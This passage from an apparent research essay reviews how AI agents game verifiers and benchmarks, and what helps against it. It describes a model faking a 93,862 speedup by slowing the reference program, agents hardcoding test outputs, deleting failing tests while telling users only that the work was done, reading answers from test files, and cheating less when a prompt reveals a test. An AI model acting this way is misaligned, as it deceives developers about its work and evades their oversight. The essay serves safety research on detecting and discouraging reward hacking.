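The method also lets the hacker read the verifier's code and lets fixers share repairs between tasks that use the same test software, which broadens the search. In one KernelBench task, a hacker with the code noticed that speedup is the reference program's running time divided by the new kernel's, so it slowed the reference program down and obtained a speedup of 93,862. Hackers without the code never found this trick in 49 attempts. A speedup that large would fail any check against the limits of the hardware, but the same trick could also produce a believable speedup of 1.5.

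The hacker and fixer were both Gemini 3 Flash. To see whether the repairs would also stop a more capable attacker, Zhong and colleagues tested them against stronger models. The table shows how often attacks succeeded:

| Attack | KernelBench, before and after | Terminal Bench, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, told to use exploits from published reports | 62% → 0% | 50% → 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, without hints | 76% → 0% | 39% → 17% |
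| Claude Opus 4.7, without hints | 61% → 0% | Not tested |

On KernelBench, the repairs worked against exploits that other teams had reported and against models that were not used in the loop. This is good evidence that skepticism can generalize beyond the examples that shaped it. But all 100 tasks in this test use the same verifier, which therefore benefited from 100 separate searches. The evaluation focused on one task, and the final verifier for that task contained repairs from 13 other tasks and no new code from work on the task itself.

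Terminal Bench tasks have much less in common. One may involve setting up a web server and another repairing a database, and each has its own tests, so a fix for one task often doesn't help with another. On this benchmark, most attacks based on known exploits still worked after the fixes. Learned skepticism seems much more likely to transfer when a new error comes from the same weakness as an old one.

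A success rate of zero is also weak evidence against rare exploits. If an exploit works once in 1,000 attempts, a test with 100 attempts would miss it about 90% of the time, but an agent that makes 10,000 attempts during training would almost certainly find it. Training would then make the exploit more common, just as best-of-*n* sampling selects the one flawed answer that the reward model overrates.

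The repairs can also block honest solutions. On KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues saved computation by using the reference solution as the solver instead of a language model. The fixer then blocked a standard way of compiling GPU code along with the exploits, and nobody noticed at first because the reference solution didn't use that method. Designers can check that a skeptical verifier accepts honest solutions only by testing ones they think to try, and these are unlikely to include a real discovery.

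### Agents judging their own results

An agent has more information about a result it produced than any outside detector has, because it observed every step, including the failed attempts. It could use this information to reject a suspicious success before anyone has to audit it.

ImpossibleBench is a set of programming tasks whose tests contradict their written instructions. It measures whether agents will "violate the spec to make impossible tests pass" (*Audit tools of the trade*, 2026). Suppose the instructions ask for a function that adds up a list of numbers, but a test expects the total plus one. A program that follows the instructions fails that test, so the highest score an honest agent can get is known in advance, and even one pass implies cheating. The agent should stop and report the contradiction, and it has all the information it needs to do so.

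Most tasks are possible, and then the agent has to work out how much a pass is worth. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a program that reads a common data format to a complete operating system kernel. The agents could see one set of tests, which checked each feature separately. A hidden set checked the same features in combination, as the written instructions said people would use them. Zhao and colleagues define the reward hacking gap as

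$$\Delta = \text{pass rate on visible tests} - \text{pass rate on hidden tests}.$$

Nearly all the agents scored close to 100% on the visible tests. For Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the gap was 43 to 48 percentage points under all three search methods. Larger tasks had larger gaps. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks whose reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and 100 points on those with more than 25,000. In one extreme case, an agent that was asked to write a compiler wrote a 2,900-line table matching the test inputs to their expected outputs.

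Giving the agents more steps did not reliably close the gap and sometimes widened it. Each step could add a fix for one visible test without making the parts work together. Search methods that keep the version with the highest visible score can also keep one that merely fits the visible tests, which is another example of the optimizer's curse.

Some of the gap is not cheating in the ordinary sense. Building features that work together is harder than building them separately, and Zhao and colleagues found larger gaps for weaker models, as one would expect if some agents failed at the harder part. The agents still had a reason to doubt their near-perfect scores, because the visible score measured features only in isolation, while the instructions described combined use. An agent could have written a few combined tests of its own and found the failures.

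### What agents report

An agent may also notice a problem and leave it out of its report. Zhang describes a coding agent that had to convert a set of tests to a new format. It deleted a failing test and mentioned this in its private reasoning, but told the user only that it had converted the tests, so the user didn't get the information that would have justified doubt. A developer who used such reports to decide which results to check would start with the wrong information.

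One remedy is to reward honest reports separately from answers. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to follow each answer with a confession, a second text stating whether it had obeyed its instructions and where it had taken shortcuts. A judge scores the confession only for honesty, and the score doesn't affect the reward for the answer.

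The separation matters because no judge is perfect. Suppose a hacked answer earns 1 point, a report that the judge accepts as honest earns another, and the judge catches a false denial with probability *d*. An agent that confesses gets 2 points and one that denies gets 2 − *d* on average, so confessing earns more even if the judge is weak. If the agent instead lost the answer's point by confessing, and both points when caught in a false denial, confessing would earn 1 and denying would earn 2(1 − *d*) on average. Confessing would then earn more only if the judge caught more than half of all false denials.

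Because the hacked answer keeps its reward under this arrangement, confession training reveals hacks without discouraging them. It also works only for hacks that the agent recognizes. An agent that believes it was supposed to maximize the score in the boat race would not report doing so as a hack.

Developers can also tell an agent not to cheat. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested this with 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks that require breaking into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% honestly. In many of the other passes, they looked up a published solution or read the answer from the test system's files.

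The strictest instructions listed forbidden behaviors and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. They reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still got some passes by cheating, and four cheated more under at least one of the added instructions. The remaining cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the test system. The models had partly learned to avoid one method of cheating without learning to reject passes obtained by cheating in general.

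A developer can also ask other agents to review a result, but this helps only if they don't share the first agent's mistakes. If ten reviewers had all learned to accept the same exploit, their agreement would add little evidence that the result was legitimate.

### Whether newer models cheat less

The newest models do cheat less in at least one independent test. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that includes a benchmark of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the benchmark has 25 scenarios and that each model attempts every variant five times. In one scenario, an agent has to free up space in a shared file store and can meet the target by deleting a large file that another team is using.

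| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5, and both Gemini 4 models in the table cheated far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. With only 25 scenarios, the margins of error are wide, and the range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. The differences between developers are as large as those between generations, so model age explains only part of the pattern.

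Auditing gets harder as cheating becomes rarer, because a larger share of alarms are false. If a model cheats in 0.8% of runs, and an auditor catches 98% of cheating runs but wrongly flags 5% of honest ones, only 14% of the runs it flags will involve cheating.

A low rate of shortcuts in tests may also overstate how well a model's restraint carries over to other work. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs in an environment built to tempt it. The rate fell to 7% when an added line said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line made little difference to Claude Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The results come from a couple of days' work on one environment, and peralice calls them very tentative, but they suggest that some of the newer model's restraint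 depends on recognizing a test.

peralice also ran a larger set of environments, on most of which Claude Fable 5.2 almost never cheated. The grader flagged a few runs, and its alarms at first looked like bugs, since the model's explanations seemed honest. On closer inspection, the model had claimed to use slightly different numbers from the ones in its code, and the difference mattered. Anyone used to false alarms could easily have dismissed these correct ones.

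### An experiment that would settle the question

Existing experiments each test part of the problem. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds exploits into command-line tasks so that a program, rather than a fallible judge, can reliably detect when an agent uses one. It also varies how much the prompt tells the agent about the exploit, so it can test whether a warning prevents exploits that the warning doesn't cover. Zhong and colleagues test repaired verifiers against exploits from outside the repair loop. Neither design checks whether the skeptical agent or verifier still accepts genuine results that look just as surprising.

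A decisive experiment would use a large set of tasks, some with a hidden exploit and some with a hidden but legitimate shortcut, matched so that both raise the observed reward by the same amounts. The designers would group the exploits by the weakness they use and keep several groups out of training. Then they would train agents with different kinds of skepticism: none, a fixed threshold on reward size, caution tuned by the return, a separate detector, and a requirement that the agent judge its own result. During training, they would repeatedly measure how many of the unseen exploits each agent rejects and how many of the legitimate shortcuts it keeps.

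A test needs about 200 independent exploits in each group to distinguish an 80% rejection rate from a 90% one, given the usual standards of a 5% chance of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Two hundred variations on a single trick would count as far fewer, as the shared verifier on KernelBench shows.

If an agent keeps rejecting unseen exploits and using legitimate shortcuts as training continues, its skepticism has generalized. If it rejects familiar exploits but uses more and more of the unseen ones, it has learned to avoid only particular exploits and can still game the rest. If it rejects exploits and legitimate shortcuts at the same rate, it has learned only to distrust large rewards.
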